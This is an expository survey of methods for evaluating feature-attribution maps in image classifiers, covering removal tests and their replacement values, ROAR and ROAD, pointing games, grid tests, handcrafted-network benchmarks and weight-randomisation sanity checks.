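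This is a worst-case result. The existence of a pair like A and B doesn't show how often the attributions of trained classifiers mislead, and training may favour smoother functions. But a user who relies on smoothness needs evidence of it in addition to the attribution. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient gives the correct direction for small enough changes, but it can also fail for larger ones.

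Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the example, two extra runs are enough, at brightnesses of 0.45 and 0.55. Between these, the amount the region adds rises from 0.45 to 0.55 in model A and falls from 0.55 to 0.45 in model B. This approach needs much more computation when the question involves many features at once.

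Another response is to give up one of the two properties. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive and keeps linearity. It defines attributions for indicator functions, which are 1 inside some region and 0 outside it, and adds them up to explain a full model. The theorem therefore does not apply to this method, but that alone does not make its attributions informative.

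Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reached negative results without requiring completeness or linearity. They ask how much an explanation narrows down the functions that the model might be. They start with all the functions in some class that give the same prediction as the model at x, and keep only those that also have the same explanation there. The explanation is informative if this smaller set has a lower Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. The gradient at one point is not informative about differentiable functions in general. It rules out many of them, but the rest can still take almost any values at other points.

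Günther and colleagues' positive results address the smoothness objection more precisely. Gradients become informative if the model is known to have small gradients and low curvature, or if the explanation comes with a guarantee that it holds throughout a neighbourhood of the image. The researchers work with tabular data, but they note that image classifiers trained to resist small perturbations also tend to have more readable gradients, which fits the theory. They leave a closer study of images to future work.

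Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness and linearity, but the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what a user can infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a result of the kind that Sarpong and Commey describe. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" presumably means that the ranking orders every pair of features. The main proof takes four lines and was checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. It assumes only that equally good models can rely on different features. If one model depends more on feature 1 and another more on feature 2, a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one model or leave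 the two features tied. This matters to someone who wants a ranking that survives retraining, but explaining one fixed classifier does not require stability across models, so the contradiction disappears.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to concept importance at the penultimate layer because G is linear, which is also why concept importance has optimal scores there. For any concept present in the image, dividing its contribution by its coefficient gives vᵢ·w, which determines how the logit responds to any change in that coefficient. But a user can change only the image, and the layers that turn pixels into coefficients are nonlinear. A user who knows that "dirt" contributes 4 to the "shovel" logit still can't tell from this whether brightening the ground would raise or lower the dirt coefficient.

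## How much do removal tests depend on what replaces the removed part?

An image classifier requires a value for every pixel, so a removal test must replace the removed pixels with some other colour. The altered image may then be out-of-distribution, or unlike the images the classifier was trained on. If the class score falls, the cause may be the lost information or this difference from the training images.

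In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

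### One photograph, four replacements

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) discusses a photograph of a husky on snow and a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow. A faithful map marks the snow, so Deletion removes it first. The result then depends on the replacement value.

Black patches have hard edges, and they cannot remove a feature that is already dark, such as the dog's nose. The average colour is less extreme but still leaves flat grey areas. Blurring keeps the snow white. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) recommends inpainting, which fills a gap with content that fits its surroundings, to avoid visual artefacts. But here inpainting replaces the snow with more snow. If the test removes the dog, inpainting may fill that gap with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky".

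An invented linear classifier makes the differences exact. Its score is the sum of each region's brightness xᵢ (from 0 to 1) times a weight wᵢ, so replacing brightness xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the score by

(xᵢ − rᵢ)wᵢ.

The last four columns give this fall for a grey of 0.4 and plausible values for the blurred and inpainted regions.

| Region | Brightness | Weight | Black | Grey | Blurred | Inpainted |
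|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.9 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | 0.5 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −1.20 |
| Nose | 0.1 | −2.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The best order for Deletion is snow, fur, nose when the replacement is black; snow, nose, fur when it is grey; and nose, snow, fur with blurring or inpainting. A linear model responds to unusual images in the same way as to ordinary ones, so these differences come entirely from what the replacements contain. In a deep network, the unusualness of the altered images also has an effect.

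None of the four columns is simply the correct one, because "without the snow" has several meanings. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three. Let x_S be the features that stay in place:

- fixed reference: f(x_S, r), where r is a chosen value such as black;
- marginal: the average of f(x_S, X′), where X′ comes from other, randomly chosen images;
- conditional: the average of f(X) over images that share the features x_S.

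The marginal and conditional versions generally agree only if the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are not. Inpainting approximates the conditional version. Under that version, the zero for snow is correct, because one patch of snow adds little to what the surrounding snow already shows. But it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the classifier relies on snow at all.

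### Rankings under eleven replacement values

Picard and colleagues prove that the choice of replacement matters even for linear models. If the replacement is zero, ranking inputs by xᵢwᵢ (input times weight) is optimal for both Deletion and Insertion, and so are the four importance scores that are optimal for concepts at the penultimate layer.

Their second result is that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which rank pixels by wᵢ, are optimal when the replacement adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel. The sign appears to be wrong, because the noise adds ½ to a pixel on average and so changes the score by +½wᵢ. Starting with the largest weights therefore raises the score fastest, which is the worst order for Deletion. The result would hold if the noise were subtracted. Their experiments, however, fill the removed pixels with noise instead of adding it, and the best order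 is then by (xᵢ − ½)wᵢ. The main conclusion still holds, since the best order depends on the replacement.

Picard and colleagues generated more than 20,000 explanations for a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They scored the explanations with up to eleven replacements. Some were single colours, such as zero or the dataset's average or median. Others were random noise, shuffled pixels, the image's own average colour, or versions of the image with scrambled spatial frequencies.

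The ranking of attribution methods under Deletion changed greatly with the replacement on both the ResNet50 and the transformer. A researcher could therefore pick a replacement that favours a particular method. Rankings under Insertion were much more stable on the ResNet50 and slightly unstable on the transformer.

Picard and colleagues do not consider Insertion's stability a virtue. They calculate that 80% of its score comes from out-of-distribution images, whereas 80% of Deletion's score comes from images that are still fairly normal. They think Insertion mostly rewards maps that quickly restore the image to one the network can handle. If they counted from the start of each curve, part of this contrast may come from the shapes of the curves. A Deletion curve that falls to zero in a straight line reaches 80% of its area in the first 55% of the steps, while an Insertion curve that rises in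 a straight line takes 89% of the steps.

If most of the Deletion score comes from fairly normal images and the rankings still change, then the rankings probably depend on the content of the replacements, as in the husky table, as well as on how strange the images are.

In 2024, Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the Deletion score from the Insertion score, and obtained more consistent rankings with the replacements they tried. Picard and colleagues tested this difference with ten replacements and twelve attribution methods and found it as unstable as either score alone. They suggest that the earlier study lacked replacements that remove a lot of information.

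### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, ROAR (Remove and Retrain). It computes an attribution map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network on the altered images. The new network has learned to ignore the replacement colour, so a fall in its accuracy should reflect lost information, and a larger fall indicates a better attribution method.

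The first check used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and the worst possible ranking, which put the twelve useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly as these were removed without retraining the model, but when the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until all twelve were gone.

On ImageNet and two other photograph collections, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a variant of the gradient) did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge detector, which ignores the network. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of noisy gradients, did far better than random. The study, including tests that kept the top pixels instead of removing them, used 2,700 networks, five trained on each of 540 altered datasets.

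ROAR's main flaw is that it tests newly trained networks instead of the one the maps explain. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies only by snow and a map correctly marks the snow. ROAR removes the snow from every photograph, and the new network can learn the dogs' faces instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes and that features can be redundant, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as closer to a measure of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

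### What the shape of the mask gives away

Retraining also lets the network learn to classify images by the patches that removal leaves behind. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and removing the object leaves a grey patch on the same side. The retrained network can use the patch's position to answer, so its accuracy stays high and the good map scores badly.

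Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this with mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class C, the altered image x′ and the mask M (the set of removed pixels),

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. ROAR should measure only the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the information the mask gives about the class. The third term can cancel the second, but it becomes zero if the altered image shows exactly which pixels are missing, as it does when they are filled with a constant colour.

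To measure how much the masks reveal about an image's class, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks for images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images.

Noisy linear imputation hides which pixels were removed by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Because neighbouring pixels may also be missing, the method solves for all the removed pixels together, then adds a little noise. ROAD (Remove and Debias) is the removal test that uses this replacement without retraining the classifier.

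The researchers used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, to compare rankings of eight attribution methods. They removed either the most important pixels first, as in Deletion, or the least important first, which produces the same images as Insertion in reverse order.

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
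| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When a constant colour replaced the removed parts, changing the order of removal produced unrelated rankings. A smoothed version of Integrated Gradients came last of four methods in one order and first in the other. With the new replacement, it came first in both. Retraining also made little difference with the new replacement, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

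The higher correlations show that ROAD is more consistent than the older tests, but they don't show that it ranks the methods correctly. Tests can give similar rankings because they share a bias. Noisy linear imputation fills gaps from their surroundings, so it would leave the snow in the husky image white, just as blurring does.

### Blurred maps score better

Later work found that ROAR and ROAD do share a bias toward blurred attribution maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, since revised for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo blurred maps before running the tests. The blurring used neither the image nor the network, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, it cannot add information about the network to a map. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three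 levels of removal.

They also give a small example in which a map scores better after losing all its information about the model. An image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the class is the value of the first. The original map marks whichever pixel the model treats as important. After the marked pixel is removed, a retrained classifier can be right 75% of the time. If the map is processed so that it always marks the first pixel, it no longer depends on the model. Accuracy then falls to 50%, which counts as a better score.

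The bias probably comes from the shape of the removed area. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same total size. With half the image removed, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, they reached 62% and 5%. Scattered gaps still have intact pixels around them, while a rectangle can hide the whole bird. Blurring an attribution map also makes its high-ranked pixels clump together.

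*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already raised this possibility. Its method performed slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, and smoothing its maps closed the gap.

The bias weakens the most striking result of the 2018 study. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. The random control also removed scattered pixels, so part of the two methods' large lead may come from the shape of the regions they removed. A random control with equally large clumps would be a fairer comparison. Still, a blurred map is not necessarily a worse explanation. Networks respond to groups of neighbouring pixels, so averaging a noisy map may produce a more useful ranking even though it adds no information.

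### When one class fills the image

The content of the scene can matter as much as the shape of the mask. In satellite images, one type of land often covers most of the picture. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) placed a black patch over part of an image that had scored 0.90 for "agricultural land", and the score rose to 0.99. When most of the image was black, the score was still 0.38.

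In another image dominated by farmland, removing the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels left the score at 0.98. The score fell to 0.64 after 50% and 0.31 after 90%. It can fall this slowly even when the map is correct, because the remaining fields resemble the removed ones. A small urban area in the same scene would disappear after a few removals, so its score would fall quickly. Deletion therefore tends to favour explanations of classes that cover a small area over those that cover a large one, regardless of how faithful the maps are. Correlation tests also become unstable when removing any small set of pixels barely changes the output, because the correlation then depends on tiny differences.

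Klotz and colleagues then varied the replacement and the removal order in IROF, a form of Deletion that removes image segments instead of pixels. They rated each version's reliability on a scale where 1 is best. A reliable test gives similar results after slight noise in the image or network and different results after noise that changes the prediction.

| Version of IROF | Reliability |
|---|---|
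| Average colour, least important first | 0.75 |
| Average colour, most important first | 0.64 |
| Black, most important first | 0.61 |
| Uniform noise, most important first | 0.58 |

Changing the order in which segments were removed made a larger difference than changing what replaced them. Klotz and colleagues explain that removing the least important segments first keeps the decisive ones in place for longer. They also warn that replacing segments with black can be physically meaningless in satellite data, since some infrared bands almost never record zero. The ratings come from a single dataset and measure consistency, so they do not show that the most reliable version of the test identifies the most faithful map.

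### A replacement image for each network

Picard and colleagues propose two requirements for a good replacement. It should remove information, which they measure by how far the logits fall, and it should keep the altered image close to the training data. They measure closeness by the distance from the image's activations to the nearest training activations, as in the OOD score for dictionaries. Existing replacements that removed more information also moved images further from the training data.

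An image that looks empty to people can also give a classifier evidence for a class. When Picard and colleagues filled the whole image with a replacement, the ResNet50 confidently predicted some class for most of the replacements.

They therefore compute a replacement for each network, by searching for an image x that minimises

‖h(x)‖²,

where h(x) is the list of penultimate activations. If these are all zero, only the constant terms of the final layer determine the logits. To keep the image fairly natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and adjust only the phases, which control where the patterns appear. The resulting images look very different from one network to another. They removed information more effectively than the older replacements while staying closer to the training data.

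Much of that success follows from the objective, because activations of zero remove all the image's evidence from the logits by construction, and their distance from the training data is at most the size of the smallest training activation. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may stop short of zero. The guarantee also covers only an image made entirely of the replacement, whereas most steps of Deletion mix the replacement with parts of a photograph, and the patches may then form edges or patterns that the network responds to. The improved trade-off is useful, but it does not show that the new rankings of attribution methods are more accurate.

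### Is zero a neutral value for a concept?

Applying C-Deletion to coefficients avoids patches and visible edges, but zero is still a replacement value. Setting every NMF coefficient to zero at the penultimate layer makes all the activations there zero, which real photographs are unlikely to do. Picard and colleagues try to get the same all-zero activations from an image.

This does little harm to a logit at that layer, where g is linear. At earlier layers, g is nonlinear and was not trained on such activations, so the output may change for the same reason as with grey patches. Measuring the distance to the nearest real activations after each removal would show how serious the problem is. HU-MCD's tests mask image segments instead, so they have the same problem as pixel tests.

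A concept coefficient of zero also means different things in different dictionaries. In NMF it means the concept is absent, while in PCA on mean-centered activations it means an average amount of the concept.

The average coefficient is an obvious alternative for NMF as well. The earlier photograph has coefficients of 4 for dirt, 1 for blade and 1.5 for fur, and their weights for "shovel" are 1, 2 and −2. If the averages over a set of shovel photographs are 3.5, 0.2 and 0.5, replacing one coefficient with its average lowers the logit by 0.5 for dirt or 1.6 for blade, but raises it by 2 for fur.

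| Importance score | Order of removal | C-Deletion, zero | C-Deletion, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times Input | dirt, blade, fur | −0.83 | 2.12 |
| Gradient | blade, dirt, fur | −0.17 | 1.75 |
| Sobol | dirt, fur, blade | 0.83 | 3.32 |

Lower is better, so the gradient now beats Gradient times Input. Replacing a concept with zero measures how much the logit depends on the concept being present. Replacing it with the average measures what distinguishes this photograph from other photographs of shovels, nearly all of which contain dirt. Fel and colleagues used only zero in their 2023 experiments, so their results do not show how their rankings would change with averages.

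An average coefficient can also produce unrealistic activations if it doesn't fit the image's other concepts. Under the conditional meaning of absence, the replacement would instead be the value that usually accompanies those concepts. But if blades almost always appear with dirt, using that value to remove "dirt" from a photograph with a blade would put most of the dirt back, just as inpainting put back the snow.

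## Can an attribution map be checked against a known answer?

Removal tests alter the image, so their results depend on what replaces the removed parts. Other tests use cases where researchers already know part of the correct map. They may know where the object is, which feature a network has to use, or that a network has lost what it learned.

### Pointing at the object

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game. The attribution method receives a photograph and a class that appears in it, such as "dog". If the pixel with the highest attribution lies on a dog, the map scores a hit. The accuracy for a class is

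hits / (hits + misses),

and the final score averages over classes. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC, where people have drawn boxes around the objects, and COCO, where they have traced the outlines. The test compares how precisely maps single out a place, and ignores whether the network classified the photograph correctly.

Small choices in the scoring matter. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes a version that also accepts near misses, to allow for errors from enlarging coarse maps. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) used a standard tolerance of 15 pixels, which makes the target nearly four times as large for an object 30 pixels square. *Playing the network backward* (2026) takes absolute values before finding the highest pixel, so strong evidence against "dog" can also count as a hit. Maps that only mark pixels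 as "in" or "out" have no highest pixel. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) solved this by adding up maps of four sizes and blurring the result.

Other scores use more of the map. Intersection over union turns the map into a region, then divides that region's overlap with the object's box by the total area the two cover. The energy-based pointing game, described in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), measures the share of all attribution that falls inside the box. *Respect the model* (2024) uses the same ratio with the object's exact outline instead of the box and calls it attribution localisation.

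A map that gives every pixel the same score gets an energy score equal to the object's share of the image. If farmland fills 90% of a satellite image, this uniform map scores 0.9, which helps explain why Klotz and colleagues found localisation metrics unreliable for large classes. A map that always marks the centre would also score well on photographs with centred objects. Both maps are useful controls because neither depends on the network.

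All these scores rely on the assumption that the network recognises an object by the object itself. Suppose that, for the classifier that recognises huskies by snow, the dog covers 30% of the photograph but supplies only 20% of the evidence. A correct map would have an energy score of 0.2, worse than the uniform map's 0.3, and its highest pixel would probably miss the dog. A map that wrongly put all the attribution on the dog would score 1. A low score therefore suggests that the map is wrong only if researchers have separate evidence that the network relies on the object, such as its output staying the same when they change the background.

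### Grids of images

The grid pointing game (GridPG) avoids part of this problem by joining several photographs of different classes into one image. For the class shown in cell i, the score is

Lᵢ = Σ A⁺(p) over pixels in cell i / Σ A⁺(p) over all pixels,

where A⁺(p) is the attribution of pixel p if it is positive and zero otherwise. The husky's snow now lies in the husky's cell, so a map can mark it without losing points. A uniform map scores 1/n² on an n × n grid. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports lower scores on 3 × 3 grids than on 2 × 2 grids, but the chance level also falls, from 0.25 to 0.11.

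The network still processes the whole grid, so one cell can affect the score for another cell's class. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid with two breeds of dog, where features of one dog influence the score for the other breed. A map that places attribution outside the target class's cell may therefore be correct.

DiFull, a stricter test, passes each cell through the network's convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own final classifier. Only the pixels in a cell can then affect that cell's class score, so any attribution outside the cell is wrong. Two cells in opposite corners contain photographs of the same class, which exposes methods that mark everything resembling the class, whether or not it affects the score.

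Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method for each test on VGG11 and ResNet18, two standard classifiers. The table describes each method at the layer where people normally use it.

| Method | GridPG | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backprop, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients | poor, often near chance | near-perfect |
| Grad-CAM | good | also marks the disconnected copy |
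| Occlusion | better at later layers than at the input | good |
| RISE | poor | poor |

Grad-CAM fails because it applies the same weight to every position in a channel. Each channel of a late layer is a coarse map of where some feature occurs, and its weight is the gradient of the class score averaged over all positions. Grad-CAM multiplies each channel by its weight, adds up the channels and keeps the positive part. In DiFull the gradient is zero in the disconnected cell, but the averaged weight applies there too, so the map also highlights the second copy. Layer-CAM, a variant that skips the averaging, does not have this problem. RISE fails because its random masks often cover pixels in several cells at once, so irrelevant pixels receive some of the attribution.

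The gradient-based methods pass DiFull almost automatically, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. They do poorly on GridPG partly because they are normally used to explain the whole network, whereas Grad-CAM explains only the last part. When Rao and colleagues applied all the methods to the final convolutional layer, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM.

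Blurring also helped on VGG11, where a heavily blurred version of Integrated Gradients at the input beat Grad-CAM at the final layer. Although blurring also improves ROAR and ROAD scores, which looks suspicious, the gain here is better justified because GridPG ignores negative attributions and blurring lets them offset nearby positive ones. Suppose two pixels in the right cell have attributions of 5 and −1, and two in another cell have 4 and −4. The unblurred score is 5/9, or 0.56. Averaging each pair gives 2 and 2 in the right cell and 0 and 0 in the other, for a score of 1. The blurred map loses pixel detail but is right about the regions, because the other cell's contributions do cancel out. The benefit depends on the network. Blurring Gradient times Input gave no systematic improvement on ResNet18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers.

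Even DiFull cannot evaluate a map within the correct cell. A map that marked the whole cell evenly would get a perfect score.

### Cues that the designer plants

Researchers can also design the task so that they know which part of the image is relevant. For their BAM benchmark (2019), Yang and Kim pasted objects into photographs of scenes and compared networks trained to name the object with networks trained to name the scene. CLEVR-XAI, from Arras, Osman and Samek, used questions about computer-drawn objects, and FunnyBirds used drawn birds with removable parts. But as in the synthetic tests of concept extraction, a trained network may not use the planted feature.

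XAI-Units, the collection of small tests from Lee and colleagues, illustrates this problem. Its image tests place shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In the balanced set, every object appears equally often on every background, so the background gives no information about the class. In the imbalanced set, some objects appear more often on particular backgrounds. The score is the share of absolute attribution that falls on the object or a three-pixel border around it. Lee and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on each set, with five random starts.

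| Network and image set | DeepLIFT | Gradient times Input | Integrated Gradients | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, balanced | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Convolutional, imbalanced | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Transformer, balanced | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Transformer, imbalanced | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.96 |

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a baseline image. Lee and colleagues conclude that the networks learned to use the background in the imbalanced set, which fits their higher accuracy. If so, the lower scores in those rows do not show that the attribution methods failed.

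The transformer's balanced result is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues suggest that transformers have less of a built-in tendency to combine nearby pixels. The network had only 2,400 training images and misclassified 18% of the test images, so it may use the background even though this doesn't help. Or it may ignore the background, in which case nearly a third of the attribution is in the wrong place. Putting the same shape on other backgrounds would help distinguish these cases. If the output never changed, the background attributions would be wrong.

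### Networks built by hand

The other way to know what a network uses is to set its weights by hand. XAI-Units does this for tabular data rather than images. Each small network computes a known function, and a method's error is the mean squared difference between its attributions and an answer key. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data and measured each method's error on them with the same key. Each cell below gives the error for the handcrafted network, then for the trained one.

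| Method | Conflict | Interaction | Informative zero | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times Input | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0 / 0.124 | 11.9 / 0.95 | 3.287 / 0.066 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0 / 0.084 | 0 / 0.35 | 0 / 0.034 |
| Shapley value (sampled) | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0 / 0.22 | 0.010 / 0.034 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0 / 0.30 | 0.352 / 0.180 |
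| LIME (linear) | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0 / 0.25 | 0.064 / 0.063 |

One feature cancels the effect of another in the conflict test and changes the weight of another in the interaction test. KernelSHAP and LIME fit a linear model to the network's outputs on altered inputs. Lee and colleagues attribute the two methods' weak results to functions that are far from linear.

Some of the other errors come from the answer key. Suppose that a feature x = 1 adds 1 to the output unless a second feature c = 1 cancels it, so the output is 0 when both are present. The conflict key assigns x its effect when c is absent, which is 1, and assigns c the cancellation, which is −1. The interaction key assigns x its effect when c is present and c its effect when x is absent, both of which are 0. The two keys therefore give different answers for the same function, since a cancellation is an interaction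 that changes a feature's weight to zero.

The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives 0.5 and −0.5. Gradient times Input gives 0 and 0, because the cancellation makes the gradients in the handcrafted network zero. Under the conflict key, the squared error per feature is 0.25 for the Shapley value and 1 for Gradient times Input. The reported errors, 0.055 and 0.175, have roughly the same ratio. A method may therefore fail this test only because it divides the credit differently. KernelSHAP's error of 0.470 is a clearer failure, since it is also meant to estimate Shapley values.

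The informative-zero test has a similar problem. It is meant to show whether methods can detect that a value of zero matters. However, the published formula calculates the answer key by setting each feature to zero and recording the change in the output. If a feature is already zero, the output doesn't change, so its attribution in the key is zero. The perfect scores in that column therefore do not show that a method can detect an informative zero.

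Handcrafted networks can still reveal definite mistakes. In a test where some inputs could not affect the predicted probabilities, DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 with the default settings of Captum, a popular software library. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a misplaced normalisation step, and it fell to zero when they followed the original design.

The results from handcrafted networks carry over poorly even to small trained networks. On logical OR, the trained networks reproduced the function almost exactly, with a mean squared error of 0.002, but the error of Gradient times Input fell from 3.287 to 0.066. The failure therefore depended on how the weights implemented the function, not just on the function. On conflicts, Integrated Gradients went from well behind the sampled Shapley value to slightly ahead of it. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads a conflict over many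 neurons, so fewer gradients become zero. They accept that results on handcrafted networks may not hold for real ones. A failure on a handcrafted network shows that a method can go wrong in a certain way, but not how often this happens in a large image classifier.

### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a check that works on any network. They replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the image, and compared the new map with the original at each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

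Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so they passed. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backprop discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map. Both methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

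Whether Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients pass the weight randomization test depends on whether the comparison includes the sign of the attributions. A bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs changed almost at once. The outline survives partly because these methods multiply by the image. In MNIST, for example, background pixels are zero, so their attribution is zero for any weights, and the digit stands out even in an untrained network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test on a few images and found that every method that leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights.

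### Three objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test measures similarity. A common choice is SSIM, the structural similarity index. For matching patches of two maps A and B, it is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed means and covariances that are not negative, the expected size of SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. It is then at most C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). With variances of 0.05 and the usual C₂ of 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1, this is about 0.01.

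Pure noise has zero covariance, so a method that output random numbers would pass the test almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their good results. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) makes passing even easier by counting a method as sensitive to a layer if SSIM falls below 0.99.

Their other objection is that randomising from the top leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. In f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is the early layers, if h does not depend on a pixel, the output does not depend on it for any g, so a faithful map should give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. Networks such as ResNet also have skip connections, which carry activations past the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class logits before and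 after were clearly correlated, so the model had partly stayed the same and a faithful map should have too.

They also report that Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score backward through the network, beat the gradient-based methods on a removal test with blurred patches. The conflict between the two tests is a reason not to rank methods by the weight test alone. But removal tests have their own biases, so this result does not show that Guided Backprop is reliable.

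Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of a sanity check depends on the task. In MNIST the digit is the only thing in the image, so maps for a trained and a random network may both correctly mark it. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop marked both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, which was about 77% accurate.

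Guided Backprop therefore depends on the weights in some tasks, though the evidence is mainly example maps. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging the change in the map over several tasks. A method could then pass because of one task, even if its maps don't depend on the weights in any of the others. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that the condition may be too weak to separate methods.

### Revised versions

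*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two revisions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison and randomises the layers nearest the image first. Averaging raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods, which counts against them, and hardly affected Guided Backprop. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise removed by averaging therefore explains only about a tenth of the gap.

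Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure. It sorts the attributions into a histogram, computes the histogram's entropy H (how evenly the values spread over the bins), and reports

(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained,

where H_random comes from the fully randomised network. A positive score is good, because a map of a random network should be less orderly. A method that ignores the weights scores exactly zero. But so would a method whose map moved from the dog to the snow while keeping the same set of values, because the histogram ignores location. If the map of the random network went completely blank, the score would be −1, even though the map had clearly responded to the weights.

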